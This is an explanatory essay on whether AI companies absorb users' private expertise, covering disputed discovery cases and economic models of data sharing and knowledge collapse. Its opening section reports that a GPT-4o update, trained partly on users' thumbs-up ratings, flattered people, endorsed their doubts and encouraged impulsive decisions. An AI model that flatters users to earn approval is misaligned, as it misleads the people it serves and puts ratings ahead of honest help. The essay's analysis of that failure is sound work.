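### When users reward the wrong answer

Users' approval can be misleading, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

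OpenAI thought that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the ratings were probably one cause among several. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and the company released it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

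The same thing could happen with the manufacturer's engineers. An engineer who suspects the bearing may give a thumbs-up to an answer that identifies it as the cause. If the real cause is the alignment, the new bearing will fail in three months, but nobody will change the rating. Developers would learn from such ratings which answers engineers like, and that is worth much less than good engineers' knowledge.

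The failure limits, but does not refute, the claim that models absorb expertise from users. Ratings from millions of people are a poor guide to expert judgement, but a developer can give more weight to written corrections, to users who are usually right, or to cases where it can check the outcome.

### How close this comes to continual learning

Cursor can update its model's weights several times a day, which comes close to continual learning, but it still collects interactions first and then trains and tests a new version. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in 2025 that most other companies trained on fixed datasets and released a new model every few months. Separate training runs were still normal when Dinneen and Vagle wrote in 2026. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* also used a fixed set of conversations, though it predicts major gains from a model that keeps updating on its own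 interactions.

The experiments suggest why a model would struggle to learn immediately from one engineer's correction. It would have to change a lot based on very little evidence, whereas Cursor needs large batches of data to make any progress. The model might also forget the correction, as Wei and colleagues' models forgot a passage once they were no longer trained on it. And a company that updated its model after every conversation would have little time to notice that the model was learning to flatter users.

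Some assistants already seem to learn as they go because a memory feature saves notes about a user and supplies them in later conversations. This doesn't change the model's weights. Next week, the engineer's assistant might have a note that she always checks the alignment, but an assistant at another plant wouldn't have that information unless the company also trained on her conversations.

### Which knowledge is easiest to absorb

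What a model can learn seems to depend mostly on how many users submit the same knowledge and how soon anyone can tell whether it worked. For the manufacturer, the evidence suggests roughly the following order, from easiest to hardest to learn.

| Knowledge | Who submits it | When the result is known | How easily a model would learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to fix a common error in the plant's control software | Programmers at thousands of firms | Seconds or minutes, when the code runs | Very easily |
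| Checking the alignment when a bearing runs hot after a belt change | Engineers at many plants | Days or weeks, and users may not report it | Fairly easily, if enough of them correct the same mistake |
| A supplier's confidential price or an internal fault code | One firm, a few times | The fact needs no test, but outsiders can't check it | Seldom, unless the firm repeats it or a developer has it rewritten |
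| Whether to repair an ageing dryer or replace it | A few managers, who rarely explain their reasons | Years later | With difficulty |
| How a failing gearbox sounds to somebody who has worked beside it for decades | Almost nobody, because it is hard to put into words | Sometimes at once, but only to the people in the room | Hardly at all from text |

A model can easily absorb the knowledge at the top of the table because so many people have it, and for the same reason no single firm was making much money by keeping it secret. The people who sell this knowledge have more to lose. A consultant may earn her living by giving 40 plants the same advice about bearings. If the plants' engineers repeat that advice in their corrections, a model could learn it even if she never submits anything herself.

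Knowledge lower in the table could become easier to learn if firms connect AI systems to more of their records. An assistant that can search the maintenance database may find that a bearing lasted two years after one repair and six weeks after another. The engineers wouldn't have to rate the advice or explain it, because the database would contain the results.

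## Reported cases of private knowledge reaching an AI company

The two most cited cases date from early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Engineers in Samsung's semiconductor business pasted confidential source code into the chatbot to find errors, and a colleague submitted a meeting transcript to have it write the minutes. Samsung limited the length of prompts and then, in May, banned such tools from company devices. At Amazon, a company lawyer warned staff in January not to give ChatGPT confidential material. The lawyer had already seen answers that closely resembled Amazon's own material.

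Secrets clearly left Samsung, and OpenAI could then train on consumer chats by default, but nobody has shown that a competitor got any of Samsung's code out of a model. Amazon's lawyer did see ChatGPT output that resembled company material, but employees' prompts are an unlikely source. ChatGPT had been public for less than two months at the time, and OpenAI had finished training the model behind it in early 2022. Public code could easily account for the resemblance.

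### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Several disputes in 2026 are harder to dismiss because in each, an AI company announced a result close to what one of its users had been working on privately.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up" under these equations, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Two of the four official versions of the problem allow a smooth outside force on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had been using such a force on the Euler equations, a simpler relative without viscosity. Buckmaster calls this a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. In a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding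 Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he says they used several companies' models and put "all our drafts for the whole of this project" into OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge find that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that somebody has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and sets its model to work on the open ones |
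| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth force |
| 6 September | OpenAI researchers and Buckmaster discuss the two results |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof, about 12 hours after the pair announce theirs |

Both sides agree that a rumour started OpenAI's effort, but they disagree about how much OpenAI knew. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI found out about the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, denies this.

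Even on OpenAI's account, which involves no user data, gossip among colleagues revealed something valuable. A rumour that someone has solved a famous problem suggests that it can be solved, which makes an expensive attempt look worthwhile. OpenAI put the price of a similar effort for a customer at $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that if a rumour can set off such an effort, researchers may stop telling each other about promising ideas.

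Buckmaster was suspicious mainly because OpenAI's proof used a force. When he heard this, he wrote, "it was a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. But OpenAI says it gave all four official versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, so it didn't need a tip to try the versions with a force. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. The strategy came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and both teams relied heavily on their work, according to Quanta Magazine.

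OpenAI's agents also proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet done. Bubeck told reporters that this proof used totally different methods from the pair's. The Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, as Scientific American notes, but two teams building on the same earlier work could well produce similar proofs.

OpenAI's denial became firmer within a day. On 8 September the company said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it was unlikely, but that it could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's "usage of our products helped improve our models". The next evening it told The New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training.

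These statements are compatible if the first was about older data. The second covers August, when the pair made their breakthrough, but not the earlier months of the project, and it doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. The dates alone don't rule out training on the pair's prompts, since OpenAI began training the new model 13 days after the breakthrough and was still training it while the agents worked. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, also said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran without live web access, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

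TNW suggests three facts would settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. Buckmaster says he paid for the tools from his research funds, which doesn't show what terms applied. He has called for an independent investigation, but says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and that he is not accusing anyone.

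The two sides also quarrelled over authorship, and Bubeck apologised for asking Buckmaster why he would ruin his career. That quarrel has little bearing on whether any knowledge passed from Codex to the model. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been beaten to a solution of one version of the problem, but they still had the expertise to go further. On 20 November, they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force, as Tao reported on his blog.

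### Andreas Thom's older chats

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, has stronger grounds for asking whether his chats were used in training. On 1 August OpenAI announced that its model Astra had settled ten open problems, one of them by constructing the first known "non-sofic" group, an algebraic object that finite structures cannot approximate in a certain sense. Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he asked OpenAI's researchers whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while working on the proof. He received a one-line reply that this had not happened. Thom thinks the reply addressed only direct access, and in hindsight he calls it dishonest.

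Thom switched off training in his settings on 29 June, so his earlier chats may have been available for training. His case has no equivalent of the two-month limit in OpenAI's later statement about Buckmaster. He was also surprised that Astra took the same route he and his colleague Gabor Kun had taken, since most researchers favoured another.

However, OpenAI acknowledged that its result drew heavily on Thom and Kun's earlier work, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026). If that work was public, the model could have found the approach without the chats. Thom doesn't claim to have proof, but he wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. He also points out that a de-identified chat still contains the mathematician's idea.

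When an AI company solves a well-known problem, its solution will often duplicate somebody's private work, whether or not the company trained on that work. Suppose 40 people are working seriously on a problem and 30 of them discuss it with a company's chatbot. If the company's model then solves the problem with any approach the group had already considered, at least one of the 30 will probably recognise the approach from their own drafts.

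### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Anthropic announced a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents found it in a 21-hour search. The system consists of an enzyme that writes DNA from RNA, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes, but nobody knows what the new system does.

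Mario Rodríguez Mestre relied heavily on Claude during his doctoral research in Copenhagen. He kept drafts of his dissertation and unpublished analyses of these systems on a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), which draws on a CNN report. He told CNN that his work and Anthropic's were "essentially the same finding". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that his team had been studying the enzymes for four years.

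Mestre doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and he says he cannot show that it was copied. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction, but Mestre thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the company's account implies. Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Experts who knew where to look could have guided the agents without seeing Mestre's drafts.

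Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. The first claim is surprising if meant generally, because Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed training on chats since 2025 unless the user opts out. The company may have meant only the particular model or Mestre's own transcripts. Nobody has said publicly whether his account allowed training.

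Independent discovery is also plausible. The agents gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of the relevant family, selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so anyone who examined the DNA beside it might have noticed the repeats. One agent wrote that it could see them "by eye", which sounds like a fresh discovery, but Anthropic chose which remarks to publish.

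Anthropic's researchers posted a preprint on 11 October, but Mestre's work remains unpublished, so outsiders can't compare the two. If he released dated drafts, they could check whether he noticed the repeats and the partner gene first. If he did, the drafts would support his claim to priority, but they wouldn't show how Anthropic came by the same finding.

### Taking a customer's market without its data

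An AI company can take business from a customer without training on anything the customer submits. In mid-2025 the start-up Windsurf sold a coding assistant that relied on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI was negotiating to buy the start-up. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also promoting its own assistant, Claude Code, to the same programmers. Kaplan's reason is plausible, since few businesses want to supply a direct rival, but Anthropic didn't need Windsurf's code or prompts to harm its business.

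The company that runs a model can see which applications send it the most requests and how quickly their use is growing, and it sets the price they pay. Suppose a start-up charges $20 a month for an assistant and pays an AI company $12 of that for the model, which costs the AI company $5 to run. The AI company earns $7 per customer. If it launches its own assistant at $15, it earns $10 per customer before other costs, while a start-up that matches the price has $3 left to pay for everything else. The AI company can capture value from the start-up this way without training on any of its data, and the start-up's best defence is to switch to another model.

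In February 2026 Anthropic added tools for legal and financial analysis to Cowork, its assistant for office work. It then added tools for other tasks, such as onboarding new employees, according to Tech Brew's *Enterprise on edge*. The article also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's leaders told investors they expected future products to replace software from Salesforce, Workday, Adobe, Slack and Atlassian. OpenAI had designed Frontier, its business system, to work with that same software.

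This is good evidence that AI companies intend to compete with their customers, although OpenAI's leaders had a reason to sound ambitious in front of investors. It does little to show that the companies learned what to build from customers' data, because anyone can see that businesses spend a lot on sales and personnel software.

OpenAI has also set up a subsidiary, backed by $4 billion, to place engineers inside customers' businesses and build AI systems around the way their staff work. These engineers could learn things that nobody would type into a chatbot. An engineer who spent three months at the manufacturer might watch an expert listen to a failing gearbox and ask her what she heard. A ban on training with customer content wouldn't clearly cover what he remembers, so the manufacturer would have to rely on its confidentiality clause. An engineer could plausibly carry one customer's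 methods to another, but no public case shows this happening.

### Firms that limit what their staff can use

In September 2026, some large customers of AI companies were restricting which advanced models their employees could use and for which tasks, according to *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Tom's Hardware, citing The Information). Others demanded assurances about their data. The customers feared that AI companies might train on their intellectual property, a worry Tom's Hardware traces to Anthropic's decision in June to retain data from customers of its Fable model.

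OpenAI and Anthropic cited their promises not to train on business data by default, but both collect metadata about how business customers use their products. OpenAI says it does so to understand how people use its services, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises the data. Tom's Hardware found little information about what the metadata contains.

A firm that restricts a useful tool gives up some of the tool's benefits, so these decisions show more conviction than a speech or a social media post would. But they are evidence that firms fear leaks, and Samsung reacted the same way in 2023 without any sign that its code had reached a competitor. Even a small chance of a leak may justify a restriction if the leak would be very damaging. Palantir had a further motive, because it sells an alternative.

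### What evidence would prove a transfer

A single invented fault code is a weak test because a model may well not retain it. The manufacturer could invent 1,000 codes, each with five possible meanings, use a random 500 in its prompts and keep the rest offline. Later it would ask a new model to pick the meaning of every code. A guessing model would get about 100 right in each half. If the model got 130 right among the submitted codes and about 100 among the others, luck would be a poor explanation, because guessing would produce a score of at least 130 in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests. The manufacturer would still have to rule out other routes, such as an employee posting the codes online.

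To test whether models have picked up a method rather than a fact, the manufacturer could describe a harmless habit in its prompts, such as doing routine checks in an unusual order, and see whether later models recommend it to other factories more often than earlier models did.

Researchers can look for the source of each step in a mathematical proof. *Who owns the embedding of your mathematics?* (Dehaye, 2026) describes a December preprint that did this for 58 steps of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. Every step had an earlier documented technique behind it, and for 48 of them an earlier argument supplied the whole step. Researchers could study OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in the same way, looking for steps that appear in Buckmaster and Alpöge's dated drafts but not in the published literature. Several such steps would be much stronger evidence than a shared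 general strategy.

OpenAI's logs of the 2.7 million messages its agents exchanged while working on Navier–Stokes could also help. If the decisive idea emerged gradually after many failures, independent discovery would look more likely. If it appeared almost complete at the start, investigators would need to find out whether it came from the prompts, the published papers or the model's training.

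Dehaye, a former number theorist who helps people recover their data from online platforms, wants mathematicians to request their own data, carry out technical audits and analyse the results together, as he has done with Uber drivers. A data request might reveal which of Thom's chats OpenAI kept, but probably not what a model learned from them. This approach would help the manufacturer less, because data protection law covers information about people and most failure records are about machines.

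An auditor searching the training records for a user's chats would have to look for summaries and rewritten versions as well as exact copies. Finding any of these would prove that the company had trained on the chats, but only a comparison with a model trained without them could show that they made a difference to the model.

A court could order a company to produce such records, though this can expose other people's secrets. Willison (2025) quotes a letter in which OpenAI objected to an order to hand 20 million ChatGPT conversations to The New York Times and the other plaintiffs.

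In the disputes over Navier–Stokes, Thom's chats and the enzyme system, nobody has publicly produced a planted fact, an audited training record or a court finding that shows a transfer. Thom's question may be the easiest to answer because it concerns one user's chats from before a known date, and OpenAI could let an auditor search the training records for them.

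## Why firms share knowledge they would rather keep, and who gains when it spreads

The manufacturer has to decide now what its staff may type into AI systems, without waiting for an auditor to prove that its methods have leaked. To decide, it needs a rough idea of what its lead is worth and how much sooner it might lose that lead.

### What exclusivity is worth

Suppose the manufacturer's knowledge of why machines fail earns it π a year while its rivals lack that knowledge, and π₀ a year once they have it. Exclusivity ends at a rate λ, which for small values is roughly the chance that it ends in a given year. The firm discounts future money at a rate r. Its knowledge is then worth

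V = (π + λπ₀/r) / (r + λ)

The term π₀/r is the value of all the income that remains after exclusivity ends, and λ weights it by how soon that is likely to happen. The denominator contains both r and λ because the firm discounts its exclusive profits for two reasons: they arrive later, and they may have stopped by then. The same formula can also be written as

V = π₀/r + (π − π₀)/(r + λ)

The first part is a floor, which the firm keeps even if exclusivity ends tomorrow. The second is the premium for being the only firm that knows. If π is $10 million, π₀ is $4 million and r is 10%, the floor is $40 million.

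| λ | Average time until exclusivity ends | V ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 100 |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 80 |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 70 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 57 |
| 0.30 | 3 years and 4 months | 55 |

If using an AI system raised λ from 0.05 to 0.30, the manufacturer would lose $25 million. To offset that loss, the system would have to earn it an extra $2.5 million a year indefinitely. Following Levie's argument, cheap diagnosis could also offset the loss by making the failure records more profitable while they stay exclusive, but π would have to double to $20 million to bring V back to $80 million.

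The floor, π₀, can also fall. If one competitor learns the manufacturer's methods, the manufacturer may still earn $4 million a year. A consultant who sells the same advice could earn almost nothing once any factory can get it from a chatbot. With π₀ at zero and λ at 0.30, her knowledge is worth $25 million instead of $55 million. Disclosure to a single rival is therefore usually less damaging than substitution, which can both raise λ and lower π₀.

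Nobody knows λ for a real firm, and much of the disagreement about user inputs is about what determines it. If manuals, simulations and hired experts will put λ at 0.30 whatever the manufacturer does, staying away from AI does not reduce its losses.

### Two rivals with the same secret

A firm may have good reason to keep using an AI system even if it is sure its inputs will leak. Suppose two manufacturers know much the same things, and each can use an AI system that learns from its users. Using it is worth 3 to a firm. But each firm's inputs also reach smaller competitors, and both manufacturers then lose 2 because they shared the same lead over those competitors. In this illustration, the manufacturer's result comes first in each cell.

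| | Rival stays out | Rival uses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer stays out | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Manufacturer uses the AI | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

The manufacturer is better off by 1 if it uses the system, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both use it and end at −1, although both would have had 0 if they had stayed out. Each firm counts the 2 that it loses from its own disclosure but ignores the 2 that its rival loses from that disclosure. Both firms use the system and end up worse off whenever the gain from using it is more than 2 but less than 4.

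Firms might keep using AI even if it does them more harm than good, because a firm that refuses loses the benefits and is still harmed by what its rivals disclose. This answers an obvious objection to Nadella, that firms would stop using AI in that case.

The table assumes that the second leak does as much harm as the first, which is doubtful if the two firms know exactly the same things. Suppose instead that the first leak lowers each firm's payoff by 4 and the second does no further harm. A firm that uses the AI alone ends at −1, so it will stay out as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. But once the rival has started, the firm ends at −4 if it stays out and −1 if it joins in. The industry can therefore settle with both firms staying out or with both using the AI, and a rumour that a competitor has signed up may be enough to move it from the first outcome to the second.

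A firm can escape the trap if it can benefit from AI without disclosing what it knows. AI providers promise this in business contracts that ban training on customers' inputs, but engineers at a rival firm may still be pasting the same know-how into personal accounts.

### When other people's data gives yours away

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how the same problem lowers the price of data. In its example, a platform wants to buy personal data from two very similar users. Information about each user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at ½, so she sells. The platform can now guess nearly everything about the second user, so she has little privacy left to protect and will sell her own data for almost nothing. Her data also reveals the first user, so the first user's price falls to almost nothing too.

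If the second user valued her privacy at 5, the two users would still sell their data for next to nothing, even though the platform would gain 2 and they would lose 5.5. A low price for data is therefore poor evidence that its owners don't mind giving it up. In the model, competition between platforms doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2022), in *The Economics of Social Data*, reach a similar result for a company that buys data from many consumers and resells it. The company has to compensate each consumer only for the harm her data adds to the harm already done by everyone else's. As more consumers sell their data, each one's data adds less harm, so the company pays each of them less.

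The value formula shows a similar effect for the manufacturer. Suppose that letting an AI company learn from the manufacturer's records would add 0.05 to λ. If no other firm has shared similar records and λ is 0.05, the manufacturer would lose $10 million and should demand at least that much. If its rivals have already raised λ to 0.25, it would lose only about $2 million. An AI company could therefore collect an industry's know-how quite cheaply after persuading the first few firms. The comparison is loose because both papers are about consumers facing a dominant buyer, while a manufacturer has lawyers and a much better idea of what its data is worth.

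Other people's data can also help you. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of patients who have different needs but have all had the same health shock, which distorts what each of them reports. Comparing the reports reveals the distortion, so each patient learns more about herself. Factories might be in the same position if they all used a sensor that read five degrees too high. In such cases the buyer has to pay more, because nobody's data reveals anybody else's, and a market can end up with too little sharing instead of too much.

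### What society gains, and why firms hoard

The −1 that each manufacturer suffers isn't necessarily a loss to the economy, because smaller competitors now have fewer breakdowns and customers may pay less. Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate how large such gains could be. In their model, every sale produces data as a by-product, just as every mile a Tesla drives produces data about driving. Tesla's data would also help Uber and Waymo, but a firm that sells its data becomes easier for a rival to replace. In their main example, selling all of its data adds 20 percentage points to the yearly rate at which a firm is displaced. This is the same kind of risk as λ, and it leads firms to hoard their data.

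| Who controls the data | Share of other firms' data that a firm can use | Consumption per person |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 45.3 |
| Consumers | 49% | 44.7 |
| Firms | 13% | 40.7 |
| Nobody may sell it | 0% | 22.4 |

In this example, people lose about a tenth of their consumption when firms hoard data, and half when selling data is banned. Even the planner would have firms share well under 100% of their data, because consumers dislike losing their privacy. Jones and Tonetti warn that these numbers are not a forecast. They assume that every firm's data is equally useful to all the others, which they say suits a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, better than a whole economy. The assumption might also suit industrial maintenance.

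Their preferred remedy is for consumers to own their data and sell it to many firms at once. In a column, *consumers should own their data*, they write that people now get Gmail partly in exchange for giving Google exclusive rights to their data, which holds back competition. The same complaint applies to interaction data. When an AI company learns from the manufacturer's corrections, other factories benefit from that knowledge through a better assistant, but rival AI companies don't get the corrections themselves.

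### Stack Overflow and the supply of new answers

All these gains depend on people continuing to produce knowledge. In Jones and Tonetti's model they do so automatically, because ordinary sales generate the data. Good explanations, however, take effort, and the standard test of whether AI discourages that effort has become Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions without pay. AI companies trained models on its answers, and programmers then began asking the models instead.

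*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) cites an estimate by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that the launch of ChatGPT cut the number of questions on Stack Overflow by 16%. *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* (Vincent and Pham) cites figures from the news site DevClass showing that by late 2025 Stack Overflow was receiving about 78% fewer questions than a year before. The 16% figure is an attempt to isolate ChatGPT's effect, while the 78% figure is the total decline, whatever its cause. Lyu and colleagues found that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles in the areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute for it, a pattern that a general loss of interest in such sites wouldn't produce.

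Gans thinks AI is nevertheless unlikely to run out of human answers. A programmer who sees a question can answer it now or hope that somebody else will. When AI deals with the easy questions, the ones that remain are harder, so somebody else is less likely to step in, and waiting becomes less attractive. In slightly simplified notation, programmers answer every question that costs them less than a threshold ĉ, which satisfies

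B + u − C − ĉ = B × δP / (1 − δ(1 − P))

B is what a contributor gains when anyone answers the question, u is a personal reward such as reputation, and C is the part of the cost that everyone faces. P is the chance that the next person to see the question will answer it, and δ measures patience. The left side is the payoff from answering a question at the threshold, and the right side is the payoff from waiting. AI lowers P, which lowers the right side, so ĉ has to rise.

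Suppose B is 8, δ is 0.9 and u equals C, with the rest of the cost spread evenly between 0 and 10. Without AI, people answer everything up to about 2.5. If AI takes over everything below 2, people go up to about 3.5. People and AI together then cover 35% of the range instead of 25%, but the part people cover falls from 25% to 15%. Gans's model therefore predicts a fall in the number of questions, so such a fall doesn't refute it. He also cites early evidence from 2023 that the questions still reaching Stack Overflow had become more complex.

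A fall of 78% in a single year is harder to explain if AI is taking only the easy questions. In the model, people stop contributing only when AI can handle every question they would answer if they knew nobody else could, which in the illustration means everything up to 8. Gans counts even this as progress because more questions get answered than before. That seems right for a fixed set of questions, but it is less convincing for a programming language that comes out next year, because nobody has yet written anything about it for a model to learn from.

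Gans lists other ways his result could fail. The site might lose so much advertising revenue that it closes, and contributors might stop if they earn less recognition or resent giving AI companies free answers. An AI company could pay for answers, but he finds that the company would not pay for some worthwhile ones. Higher pay also makes everyone more likely to answer, which restores some of the temptation to wait for someone else to do it.

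He also assumes that when the AI fails, the user takes the question back to the public site. Vincent and Pham think users now put that effort into working with the AI. A programmer who spends an hour fixing a bug with a coding agent leaves a richer record than most Stack Overflow answers, but it is stored on the AI company's servers. Programmers still help one another, they argue, because the next model learns from these records and AI companies sell access cheaply. Companies could end that cheap access at any time, for example by replacing a $200-a-month plan with a $100,000 package for managers who want to replace their staff.

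### Knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) makes the bleakest prediction. It divides knowledge into general knowledge, such as how bearings wear out, and knowledge of a particular case, such as what is wrong with one dryer. A good decision needs both. An engineer who works out what is wrong with the dryer also learns a little about bearings in general, and some of that reaches other engineers. But she does the work to fix her own machine and doesn't take the benefit to others into account. If an AI agent tells her what is wrong, she saves the effort, and other engineers lose her small contribution to general knowledge.

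General knowledge also goes out of date, as new machines replace old ones. If X measures how precise a community's general knowledge is, E what its members' efforts add, and s how fast the world changes, then

1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + s

If s is 0.1, for example, effort of 5 keeps X steady at 5. If AI causes people to cut their effort to 2, X falls to about 3.6 and stays there. But effort may not stay at 2, because working out a particular fault is worth less to someone who understands bearings less well. People might then reduce their effort further, and X would fall again.

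This spiral ends in collapse if effort responds too strongly to its reward. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by 4%. When knowledge is already very low, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, people would cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little to stop the remaining knowledge from disappearing. With an elasticity below 4, they would still preserve some knowledge, although more accurate AI would leave them with less. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that rules such as minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic.

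In their model, the damage comes from people no longer working things out, so it would happen even if AI companies never trained on anyone's inputs. Training on inputs might help, since better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare in the model. A manufacturer that refuses to let an AI company learn from its corrections protects its lead, but it also withholds one of the few contributions its engineers still make to general knowledge.

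How the pooling is done also matters. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning, and that replacing them with a single global system worsens learning in at least one respect. That favours a maintenance model shared by an industry over one chatbot for everybody.

The most serious objection to *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, raised in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), is that its main model doesn't allow AI to produce general knowledge. The Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's agents is about as general as knowledge gets. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that generates its own data. They find the same dynamics as long as such data is an imperfect substitute for human effort, but the low point is then above zero, a much milder outcome than collapse.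 *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also points out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that adding the missing older people would change its conclusions about stability.

These gaps make the policy proposals look premature. The MIT Stone Center summarises them as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A regulator would have to set the cap very precisely. In the model, when collapse is possible and a very large community pools its knowledge, the best level of accuracy is more than 80% of the way to the level that causes complete collapse.

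### Paying people to be original

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models people who produce content for AI companies to train on. If the companies can take the content without paying, creators in the model make no effort. Strong property rights help less than one might expect, because a single large buyer can hold the price down.

Suppose a creator's work doesn't resemble anyone else's, each unit of her effort is worth 1 to the AI company, and effort h costs her h²/2. Society does best when one more unit would cost her as much as it is worth, which happens at h = 1. If the company pays a price p per unit, she chooses h = p, so the company earns h − h². This is highest at h = ½, so she does half the work that would be best for society.

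For a very large group of creators who all follow the same trend, effort falls only to about 79% of the best level. Their work is so repetitive that even the ideal amount is small, and the buyer gains little by reducing it further. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty", meaning that original work falls further short of the best level, not that it earns a lower price.

They add that good models could make this worse over time. As conventional creators rely on AI, their work becomes even more alike and less valuable to the AI company, and the price it pays falls until original creators leave. This depends on the company paying everyone the same price because it can't tell who is original. Competition among AI companies should also weaken the effect, since creators could sell to whichever paid best.

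### Why the models disagree

The models reach opposite conclusions mostly because they start from different reasons for producing knowledge.

| Model | Why people produce knowledge | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | They don't try to: data is a by-product of sales | More firms can learn from it | People consume more |
| Gans | They like to see questions answered and want recognition | AI answers the easy questions, and the rest return to the public site | People answer harder questions |
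| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | They need to solve their own problems | AI solves these but adds no general knowledge | Shared knowledge shrinks and may vanish |
| Dai and colleagues | AI companies pay them | AI companies take the work for nothing, or one buyer sets the price | People do no work, or too little |

All of these reasons can apply inside one factory. The manufacturer's failure records are a by-product of diagnosing faults, which its engineers will keep doing because the plant would otherwise stop. An AI company that learned from the records would reduce their value without reducing the supply. But a consultant may not spend two years developing a new gearbox test if a chatbot will be giving it away by the time she finishes. Trainees are the most likely to behave as Acemoglu and colleagues fear, since they learn about bearings by struggling with faults that an AI system can now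 diagnose for them.

### Hiding knowledge or bargaining over it

Firms that can't stop knowledge from spreading can avoid putting it into words. The manufacturer could tell its engineers to reject a wrong answer without explaining why. That would protect its lead, but the assistant would be less help with the next fault, and new staff would have fewer explanations to read. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, expect more secrecy of this kind if AI companies keep taking information without giving its producers a stake in the gains.

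They want producers of information to negotiate as a group instead. In the game with two manufacturers, each firm acting alone would use the AI without asking for anything in return. Together they could refuse unless the AI company paid each of them more than 1, which would leave both better off than if they stayed out. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary with a similar role, which would also pay the most original contributors according to what they add. They assume that it knows what each person contributed, and admit that a real one wouldn't.

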